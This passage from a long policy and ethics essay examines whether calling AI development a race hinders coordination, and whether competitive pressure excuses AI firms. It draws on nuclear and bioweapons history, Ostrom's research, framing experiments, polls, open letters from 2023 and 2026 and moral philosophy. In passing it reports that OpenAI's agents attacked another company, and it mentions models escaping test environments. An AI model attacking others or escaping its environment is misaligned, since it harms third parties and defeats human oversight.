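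York and Holloway disagree less than they seem to. Stalin would probably have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did, but the United States could probably have safely waited to see. York himself put the chance of preventing the bomb well below 50 percent, but thought that chance worth a small risk. Stalin died in March 1953, so a delay of a few years would also have left the question to leaders who took arms control more seriously. Truman was wrong to say he had no choice, even if he was right about the Russians.

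### Giving up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep some ability to use such weapons.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that secretly developed germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

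The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest example for people who think that rivals exploit restraint. The United States gave up its biological weapons and signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the same treaty but expanded its programme. American intelligence suspected cheating but failed for years to see its scale.

Even so, Nixon's decision probably served American interests. His officials had concluded that germ weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much military use, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to build, so a superpower had good reason to discourage everyone from developing them. The Soviet Union spent heavily on its secret arsenal and won no known concession with it. There is also little reason to think that continuing the American programme would have stopped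 the Soviet one, which began in the 1920s and had grown alongside the American one for a quarter of a century.

This defence covers only the balance between the two countries. Soviet laboratories worked on smallpox and plague, and an accident with either could have killed people everywhere. Restraint by one side was not enough to remove that danger.

Some people on the Soviet side also believed that their rival was cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, said he had thought the Americans were secretly continuing their programme until he toured their old sites in late 1991. The historian Raymond Garthoff reported that American intelligence had encouraged this belief around the time the United States renounced biological weapons, by feeding Moscow false information about a hidden programme. It is hard to say how much this affected Soviet decisions.

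### How far the cases apply to AI

In each case officials had to guess what a secretive rival was doing, and their guesses were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They overestimated Germany's bomb project and the Soviet missile force. But the first Soviet atomic bomb came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, and the Soviet germ weapons programme, which included Biopreparat, was far larger than most Americans suspected. So the record doesn't support assuming that claims about a rival's progress are exaggerated, and a critic who cites the missile gap against claims about China also has to account for Biopreparat.

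Pressure from a rival doesn't explain why Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, since the Soviet Union was better armed in 1969. Nixon's advisers spent about six months comparing options, and they recommended giving up a weapon the country could easily replace. An AI company asked to slow down has no such substitute for its best model. It may also lose customers to competitors, whereas the American bomb laboratories worked only for the US government, which couldn't switch to a Soviet supplier.

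In an article for CEPA, James Lewis, who sees the competition over AI as mostly commercial, also doubts that last century's arms races are useful precedents. He observes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. His objection is strongest against analogies with missiles, which have no civilian use and sit in silos until a war, and weaker against the analogy with the hydrogen bomb debate, which was about whether to develop a weapon whose power nobody could yet predict.

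York could treat a gap of a few months between first tests as harmless because it took years to go from a prototype to a large stockpile. A company can offer a new AI model to millions of customers on the day it finishes testing, so a gap that was safe in 1953 might not be safe now.

The Fermi–Rabi proposal depended on the fact that no country could be sure it had a hydrogen bomb without setting off an explosion that other countries could detect. A laboratory can train and test an AI model indoors. Satellite images may show the data centre, but not whether it is serving customers or training a more dangerous system. AI is closer to germ weapons in this respect. The same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, and a ban without inspections failed to stop the Soviet programme. An agreement on AI would probably need inspectors inside the buildings, something Stalin's government would never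 accept.

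## Does naming the trap help or hinder coordination?

In 1949 Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi saw a possible way out of the hydrogen bomb race, but their advice stayed secret. Since 2023, people who want to slow AI down have instead argued in public, in open letters and essays that describe AI companies as stuck in a race that few of them want. They hope that saying so will help the companies get out, but they often use the same words that critics of race rhetoric object to. If race talk can bring about a race, theirs might too.

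A public description of a trap can help the people in it by showing them that others may want to get out too. Companies can't learn this by watching each other, because those that race reluctantly behave like those that race eagerly, and each may assume that its rivals are eager. The description can also point to a remedy, such as a rule for every company and inspectors to check compliance.

But a manager who hears that competition forces every company to hurry will expect her rivals to hurry, and she will have a respectable reason to hurry before they do.

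Suppose lab A would slow down if it thought lab B was more than 50 percent likely to do the same, and it puts the chance at 45 percent. If B's chief scientist says publicly that he would welcome a joint slowdown, A might raise its estimate to 60 percent and slow down. If he says that no lab will ever slow down while others continue, A might lower its estimate to 30 percent and speed up. He could sincerely hold both opinions. His words could change A's decision because the labs are in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would race whatever it expected the other to do, so describing the trap could help only by persuading someone else, usually a government, to change the rewards.

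### Prisoners who can change the rules

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom called models of such traps, including the prisoner's dilemma, dangerous as metaphors. Economists used these models to explain why people overgraze pastures and empty fishing grounds. Ostrom accepted their logic, but she objected that theorists hold certain constraints fixed for the sake of analysis, and people who apply the models to a real place then assume that the constraints are fixed there too, unless an outside authority changes them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosecutor keeps the prisoners apart and sets their sentences, whereas fishermen can talk, watch each other's boats and agree on new rules.

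Her complaint resembles the charge of naturalizing, except that she made it against social scientists instead of chief executives. She supported it with cases such as Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred fishermen had fought over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they began drawing lots each September for named locations and then moving along by one location a day, so that everyone got a turn at the best spots. A fisherman whose turn at a good spot had come would notice at once if somebody else was there, so the system needed no paid inspectors.

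Another of her cases was literally a race. Cities and water companies near Pasadena, California, were pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, because the others could take any water that one of them left in the ground. Pasadena sued the rest in 1937. The court asked a state agency to measure how much water the basin could supply, and once the pumpers had the same figures, they negotiated. All but one agreed to cut their pumping in proportion, and in 1944 the judge imposed the agreement on the one that refused. The pumpers had known for years that the water level was falling, but they got out of the race with a measurement they all trusted and a court that could bind a holdout.

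Ostrom also studied failures, such as the fishing grounds at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where local fishermen had failed to limit the number of boats. She concluded that users are most likely to adopt better rules when most of them agree that they will suffer otherwise. It also helps if a change would affect them in similar ways, if they expect to keep using the resource for a long time, if they can easily check on each other, if they trust each other, and if the group is small and stable.

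Coordination is easier when the parties agree about the harm and are few in number. Open letters about AI try to create that agreement, and there are few frontier firms. But the firms do badly on most of the other conditions for coordination. A rule that slows everyone down suits the leader better than the company in fifth place. Checking compliance is expensive, the companies trust each other little, and the governments trust each other even less.

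Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner later measured the effect of talk alone. In the experiments in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), groups of eight students repeatedly decided how much to take from a shared resource. Groups that couldn't communicate earned about a fifth of what they could have earned together. Groups that could talk once earned a little over half, although nothing bound them to what they said. Groups that talked once and also chose to set up their own fines earned about nine-tenths, even after paying for the fines.

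### Changing the name of the game

Ostrom's students could make promises, whereas the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross changed only what they called the game. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), they had Stanford students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money, telling some that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game". In the first round, about a third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two-thirds of the Community players.

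The students' dormitory advisers had picked the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but their picks did not predict who cooperated. People who knew the players also expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. The researchers got similar results with trainee pilots in the Israeli air force, whose instructors made the predictions.

A team led by the economist Tore Ellingsen confirmed the effect in *Social Framing Effects* (2012) and tested why it happens. The word "community" might make people want to be generous, or it might make them expect generosity from the other player. If it made them want to be generous, it should still work when only one player has a decision to make, but it didn't. The effect also vanished when one player moved first and the other could see the move. The team concluded that names change what people believe about each other, not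 what they want.

If this finding carries over to AI, race talk does the most harm between rivals who can't see what the other is doing, and matters less where one side can check. It would then matter more between the US and China than between two companies that both have outside evaluators in their offices.

The effect of a game's name may not carry over very far to AI companies. Students playing a stranger for small sums know almost nothing about him, so the name is one of the few clues they have. A chief executive has dealt with her rivals for years and has a finance department to estimate what a delay would cost. The experimenters also had no stake in the game, whereas a company that calls AI a race usually has a stake in it.

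People who learn the theory of such traps may behave worse in them. The economist Robert Frank and two colleagues reported in 1993 that economics students defected in about 60 percent of their prisoner's dilemma games, while students of other subjects defected in about 39 percent. But the economics students may have been more inclined to defect before they studied the subject.

### Messages to the public

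Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested arguments about an AI arms race on the American public. They told every respondent that leading analysts believed such a race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of three short news articles:

- A senior security official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
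- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking's article carried the same warning and added that people should use AI for the good of all.

All of them then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

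On average, Americans weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on investment barely predicted their views on cooperation. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent but didn't noticeably raise support for cooperation. The official's argument and Hawking's warning had no clear effect on either answer.

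The one positive result may be partly luck, because it is hard to see why a warning of war would work when Musk gives it but not when Hawking does. If none of the articles had any effect and the six comparisons (three articles, two statements each) were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. The experiment also can't show how race talk compares with not mentioning a race, because every respondent had already heard that the race was starting.

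Informal experiments on internet forums have had mixed results, and their samples are too small to settle the question. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with 42 people, about half first imagined being a US president whose advisers urged a military strike to stop a Chinese AI breakthrough. They then gave slightly higher chances than the others did to various kinds of US–China cooperation over the next century, for instance 28 percent instead of 23 for mutual inspection of laboratories. Two other pilots, with 39 and 40 people, found that such exercises made no significant difference to attitudes.

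Polls from 2026 suggest that Americans still want both things. In June, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 percent thought it not too or not at all important. The share calling it extremely or very important was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats, and more than twice as high among people over 65 as among those under 30.

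In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports on a poll by Change Research, which works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. Yet in the firm's March 2025 poll, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

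The race narrative hasn't persuaded most voters to give up safety rules, although politicians have pressed it for years. But voters who tell pollsters they would risk losing the lead might answer differently after a campaign on the issue. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, whereas Epoch AI puts Chinese models about seven months behind. People who believe their side is losing will probably be harder to persuade that it has time to spare.

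### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known attempt to end the race by public appeal, both described a race and proposed a way out of it. Its more than 31,000 signatories said AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" and called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.

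No lab paused in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training more powerful AI systems. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing. He also said he hadn't expected the letter to stop them.

His explanation assumes that the executives wanted to pause, and at least one of them may not have. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. He argued that the models of the day couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that was his opinion at the time, no assurance about his rivals would have changed his mind. Naming the trap doesn't help people coordinate if they don't think they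 are in one. Musk did sign the letter, but in the same month he incorporated xAI, a new competitor.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked for much less. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. In the text reprinted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories write that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace for everyone. They call for an international effort to develop those tools.

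Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count at the time, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, though the best-known people signed at a much higher rate. Hardly anyone from Musk's company signed.

Mowshowitz attributes this support to the wording. The signatories asked for preparations rather than a slowdown, and wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", so someone who thought a slowdown premature could still sign. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the commentator Nathan Lambert prefers "pacing" to "pause" even though he thinks nobody can measure the frontier.

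When many people can accept the same wording, each of them may understand it differently. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants superintelligence research to stop, complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Rivals learned from the letter that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but not how bad things would have to get before any signatory would use it.

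Some of the commentary was gloomier than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluded that everyone had to coordinate to survive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presented it as a consensus that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. The same article reported Altman's remark that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. One short pause doesn't refute the general claim, but a reader at another company could have learned more from it than from a statement that pauses don't happen.

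We know little about what the letter changed. A few observers said it had made them more hopeful, and Mowshowitz took it as evidence that such a letter could win this much support. One would expect these reactions if people had underestimated how many others were worried. But the letter also came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and that disclosure would have raised support for almost any similar proposal. The United States has since opened a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of a system for setting the pace of AI development.

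An earlier letter, about military contracts rather than speed, shows more clearly how naming the trap can help. In early 2026 the US Department of War pressed AI companies to drop limits on how it could use their models. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating over the terms it had turned down. As TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports, workers at the two companies wrote that the department was dividing them with the fear that the other side would give in, a strategy that works only "if none of us know where the others stand". Describing the trap in a signed letter also weakened it, because staff at each company learned from the signatures where some of their counterparts stood. But the signatories didn't decide which contracts their employers accepted.

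### Amodei's essay and its China condition

Amodei used the employees' phrase as the title of his September essay. Anthropic could take the first of his three steps, admitting outside evaluators, by itself. The other two required companies in democracies to agree on limits and governments to negotiate with China.

Other executives replied within a day or two. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman as agreeing on the need to pace the frontier and promising to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed. Only Altman's reply contained a commitment that others could check. It shows that a rival will sometimes match a specific step quickly, at least when the step involves fairly little sacrifice and refusing it would look bad.

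Limits on speed are harder to match, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A joint decision by AI companies to release better products more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei asked for waivers. Altman answered that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation before starting to work on safety. That is true of evaluators, but much less clearly true of a shared speed limit.

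Not everyone took the proposal as an attempt to solve a shared problem. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order is easier for the leading company to support. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself.

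The most common criticism of the essay was about China. Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit. In her account, Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, such as China's electricity supply, even though China is short of the advanced chips needed to turn that electricity into computing power.

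Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same systems as a government's obedient weapons when it discusses China. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would also run the risks of misalignment. But if those risks are as large as he believes, a Chinese government that understood them would have its own reason to slow down, and he gives that possibility much less weight than the danger that it wouldn't slow down.

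The condition may also be less necessary than he thinks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs would be thirteen to fourteen months behind, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Much of the lead would therefore remain if American companies held back new models for longer. This is one analyst's estimate, and it is less reassuring about limits on computing power, which would reduce the lead.

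Abroad, the essay had the effect that the hindering mechanism predicts. The *Global Times*, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A state newspaper had reasons to write that regardless of the essay, and Xi was still asking for coordination on AI safety in November. But Amodei had offered the American companies a way out of their race with each other while telling China that those companies had to stay ahead of it, and each audience responded to the part about itself.

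In November Anthropic went further on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait 14 days after training any new model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He had also proposed a law that would impose such waiting periods on everyone and let regulators block unsafe training.

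The promise about evaluators has fared less well. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote in December that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, because the companies had trade secrets. He also took up the writer Scott Alexander's question to Amodei about whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, because AI has benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason involves a race. If the other two are enough, he isn't trapped into rejecting a pause, because he would reject one even if everybody else joined.

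That answer would be more useful to his rivals than another description of the race, because they would learn how he ranks the outcome in the game tables where everyone stops.

### The White House accord

Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of AI development.

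The accord's wording differs from that of the letters. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a sentence that makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories say they will do so whether or not a law requires it. The quoted passages don't mention competitive pressure. A company that has promised to keep its own systems under control can't easily use its rivals' carelessness as an excuse later. But signatories who don't mention the shared problem also don't have to propose a shared solution.

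The Pasadena water users had a single agency that measured the basin for all of them, and a court they could turn to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits. If one company broke its promise, the others could only complain or break theirs. The signatories did write that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law one day. The regular meetings might matter more than the four layers if the companies use the meetings to agree on how to check each other.

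### Which words matter

The letters of 2023 and 2026 both said that competition was driving the labs. The first asked for an immediate halt and got nothing from any lab. The second asked for the means to slow down together and won the support of two of the leading labs. If the word "race" discouraged cooperation by itself, the second letter should have failed too. This is weak evidence, because by 2026 AI was far more capable and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. But it fits the other evidence, which suggests that the word affects cooperation less than the rest of the message does.

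The harm appears to come from claiming that nobody will ever stop, as the phrase "an inevitable race" does. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since companies did stop for short periods in 2026, and it makes everyone expect less restraint from the others. Calling the race "a shared problem with a known exit" is useful only if the exit exists. A speaker who promises one but can't say who would check compliance, or what would happen to a cheat, gives rivals no better reason for trust than they had before. In Ostrom's experiments, talking helped by itself, but groups did best when they also agreed on fines.

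A company that feels trapped could therefore say, "We won't slow down alone for more than a few weeks, but we would slow down for a year if these three companies did, and this is how they could check." This is still race talk, and it may be accurate, but it also gives rivals a next step, which a statement that competition leaves no choice does not.

Nobody seems to have tested this difference directly. Researchers could have people play the same assurance game after reading one of three messages: one that calls it a race nobody can leave, one that calls it a race everyone dislikes, and one that adds a way for players to check each other's moves. If the first two messages led to the same amount of cooperation, critics could stop worrying about the vocabulary and concentrate on the checking.

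## Does competitive pressure excuse those who yield to it?

People who call AI a race that nobody can leave may discourage their rivals from slowing down. The claim also lets a company that releases a dangerous model blame the market. Market pressure may explain the release without excusing it. Gambling debts explain why a bookkeeper stole from his employer, but few people would forgive him because of them.

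*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) proposes that as competition intensifies, companies listen less to their own ethics staff, even if they have responsible AI offices, because those offices often lack the power to change a decision. A legislator could use this explanation to decide what to require of companies, but it doesn't excuse an executive who overruled her ethics staff, especially if she was the one who gave them no authority.

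Duress can excuse a crime, but criminal courts in England and the United States generally accept it only when somebody threatened death or serious injury. They also generally refuse it to a person who joined a gang knowing what its members might make him do. Both limits count against the frontier firms, because losing market share is not a threat of violence and the companies entered the race voluntarily. Some have since signed contracts for chips and servers that make slowing down riskier for them.

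Ordinary morality is more lenient than criminal law, and pressure can reduce blame without removing it. An owner who would have to dismiss her whole staff has a better excuse than one who would lose a tenth of his profits. But the excuse has to be proportionate to the harm. An executive who thinks his product has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe can't excuse building it by pointing to a fall in sales, and the more dangerous he thinks it is, the weaker that excuse becomes.

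Pleading duress also means admitting that the act was bad. Many people in AI companies don't admit this. They offer a justification rather than an excuse when they say that the world is safer with them in the race than without them.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

This is the replaceability argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. If our company doesn't build advanced AI, another company will.
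2. The other company will build it about as soon.
3. Its AI will be at least as dangerous as ours.
4. Our joining won't make other companies hurry or take less care.
5. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

If all five are true, the company does nothing wrong by joining. If the other company's AI would be more dangerous, joining even does some good.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). In his main example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas-chamber attendant could say the same. Most people feel that this defence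 must fail, but he thinks it is hard to say why if we judge acts by their consequences.

The usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", doesn't help much. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that we have to describe the act accurately when we ask this. The question then becomes "What if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it?", and the answer is that nothing would change.

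Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job are a better objection. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, which the next applicant might not have done. If he refuses on principle, he may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover concedes that the side effects won't always be decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to take the job.

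The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker for a frontier firm than for a single engineer. An AI company can usually replace an engineer, but a frontier firm is much harder to replace because few others have the money and chips. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls the argument from inevitability misleading and treats it as the latest version of technological determinism. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that another company would build a system, a company that builds it raises the chance that it exists by 10 percentage points, and so bears some responsibility. The replacement may also come a year later, which gives regulators more time to prepare if they know what is coming.

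A company is least able to judge itself on the claim that its replacement would be at least as dangerous. Companies can't all be the safest, but each has reason to think well of its own precautions.

The claim that joining leaves the others unaffected is probably the weakest. Glover uses the term "spirals" for cases where the number of people doing something influences how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a spiral among AI companies, in which one company's cuts to safety give its rivals a reason to cut theirs too. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players also responded to their opponents' earlier moves. Players who fell behind took more risks, so even a careful company can make its rivals more reckless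 by getting ahead of them. In Karen Hao's account, rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT's release, which suggests that a careful company can have this effect before it has sold anything.

### When joining lowers the risk

Suppose several companies are racing to build a powerful AI system, and there is a 20 percent chance that the winner's system will cause a disaster. A more careful company is thinking of joining. At the same speed, its own system would carry only a 10 percent risk, and it would have a 25 percent chance of winning. But its entry would make everyone hurry, itself included, and this would add some amount *h* to the risk whoever wins. In percentage points, the total risk if it joins is

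0.25 × (10 + *h*) + 0.75 × (20 + *h*) = 17.5 + *h*.

Joining therefore lowers the risk if *h* is less than 2.5 points and raises it if *h* is more. In general, joining helps only if

chance of winning × safety advantage > risk added by haste.

The result changes a good deal with fairly small changes in the assumptions:

| Newcomer's chance of winning | Its safety advantage | Change in everyone's risk | Total risk (20% if it stays out) |
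|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points | +1 point | 18.5% |
| 25% | 10 points | +4 points | 21.5% |
| 10% | 10 points | +1 point | 20% |
| 25% | 3 points | +1 point | 20.25% |
| 25% | 10 points | −2 points | 15.5% |

In the fourth case, the newcomer has lost most of its caution because it needs to raise money and sell products. In the last case, its rivals copy its safety methods, which lowers the risk by more than the extra haste raises it. The best argument for joining probably rests on this last case, because it doesn't require the newcomer to win.

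The argument is more dangerous when several companies use it. Suppose there is one company, with a 20 percent risk, and three others join it. Each newcomer believes that it is 10 points safer than the first, that it has a one-in-four chance of winning, and that its entry adds 2 points to everyone's risk. By its own estimate, each newcomer does some good, because it lowers the risk by 2.5 points and raises it by only 2. If all three are right about their safety, the total risk falls from 20 to 18.5 percent. If they are no safer than the first company, it rises to 26 percent.

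A company could have been wrong to join the race and still be right to stay in it. In the second row of the table, the newcomer raised the risk from 20 to 21.5 percent by joining. If it now leaves and its rivals keep up their new pace, the risk rises to 24 percent. Its executives could truthfully say that leaving would make things worse, but like the man who joined the gang, they would have helped create the problem.

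Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who estimate them usually have a fortune at stake. Founders should therefore want strong evidence before they use these estimates to justify starting an AI company.

### Whether only the difference matters

Some philosophers reject the premise that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free the rest if he shoots one himself. Williams didn't say that the traveller should refuse, but he denied that it was obvious he should accept, because people are responsible for their own acts in a way that they aren't for the acts of others. Glover replies that a man who let nineteen people die to avoid killing one himself would be giving too much weight to his own moral purity.

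Glover's reply also counts against an engineer who knows she could make an AI lab safer but stays away to avoid being associated with it. But unlike the traveller, she has to guess how many people she would save, and a salary may influence her guess.

Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, who have to push harder, but that a person who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, answers that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. The objection to a company that speeds up while its rivals hold back doesn't need this stronger claim, because the company, like the person who stops pushing, makes it harder for the others to keep holding back.

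Derek Parfit gave a more general answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that makes no difference by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Frontier firms that each cite competition from the others as an excuse are in a similar position.

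### Who answers for a structure

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked out what people owe when many of them contribute to a harm that none intended, using the clothing industry as her example. Factory managers who pay very little and force workers to stay through the night say competitors would otherwise undercut them. Many are in fact close to insolvency, and the exporters who hire them are under pressure from the famous brands.

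Young distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Under the liability model, people are to blame for past harm they caused unless they acted involuntarily or had a good excuse for not knowing. She would keep this model for managers who beat workers or break labour laws. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, because no single shopper or factory can change the industry.

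Both main claims in the dispute over AI can therefore be true, because people under structural pressure can still have obligations. Young's approach also suits a danger that lies mostly in the future, because it can assign responsibility before a disaster happens.

Not everyone bears the same responsibility. In a talk that Carnegie Council summarizes, Young named four things that determine a person's share: power over the process, privileges gained from it, an interest in changing it, and the ability to organize others. In *What Is Structural Injustice?* (McKeown, 2024), Maeve McKeown puts more weight on power. She argues that structures make some choices harder but do not force anyone, and that powerful people have more "elbow room" because they can better bear the consequences. Frontier AI firms are more like the brands at the top of the clothing industry than the factories, which are under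 the most pressure and have the least power.

AI executives can set release dates, and legislators listen to them. If an executive says competition prevents him from being careful, he has no competitive reason to oppose a rule that would bind his rivals equally. He can object that the rule wouldn't bind foreign companies, but then he has to show that this particular rule would let them catch up.

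Investors gain a great deal from the race but often have less control over it than the companies do. For example, outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. But a fund that owns shares in several AI companies loses little when one takes customers from another, so it has a weaker excuse than any of the companies. It can also set conditions before it invests.

Young saw no excuse for American governments that failed to enforce labour standards, but she was more sympathetic to poor countries that weakened their rules because they desperately needed foreign factories. A small country that relaxes its rules to attract a data centre may have a similar excuse. The American and Chinese governments don't have that excuse at home, where each can bind every company at once. Each does face a foreign rival it can't bind, but this is a reason to propose limits that both sides can check. Neither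 has accepted such limits so far.

An individual researcher has little power, and one who says "they would only hire someone else" is probably right. The Manhattan Project went on when Joseph Rotblat left it. But the excuse probably fails for a whole department, because researchers are much harder to replace in large numbers. They are also well paid and can usually find other work. The OpenAI employees who got their chief executive reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave could use the same threat to demand better safeguards.

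Critics think Young assigns blame too rarely and misidentifies who is responsible. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the American people's guilt for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. A similar worry applies to AI, because an executive who misled his board about safety tests could appeal to shared responsibility to play down his own guilt. Young would answer that the liability model still applies to him. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A rich foundation with no stake in AI might be able to do more about the race than a cleaner at a data centre, so it seems odd to say that only the cleaner has a duty to try.

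### Opponents of the race who join it

The best defence of the firms is that someone can enter a bad contest in good faith while openly campaigning to end it. A politician may accept large donations because she can't win without them, and then vote to ban them. She is not a hypocrite if she would obey the ban. Amodei claims this position when he calls for companies to slow down together.

Glover thought that a weapons scientist who campaigned against weapons research would seem a hypocrite and persuade few people. David Sacks did question Amodei's motives, but insiders also have advantages that Glover's scientist lacked. Amodei's rivals answered his proposal within days.

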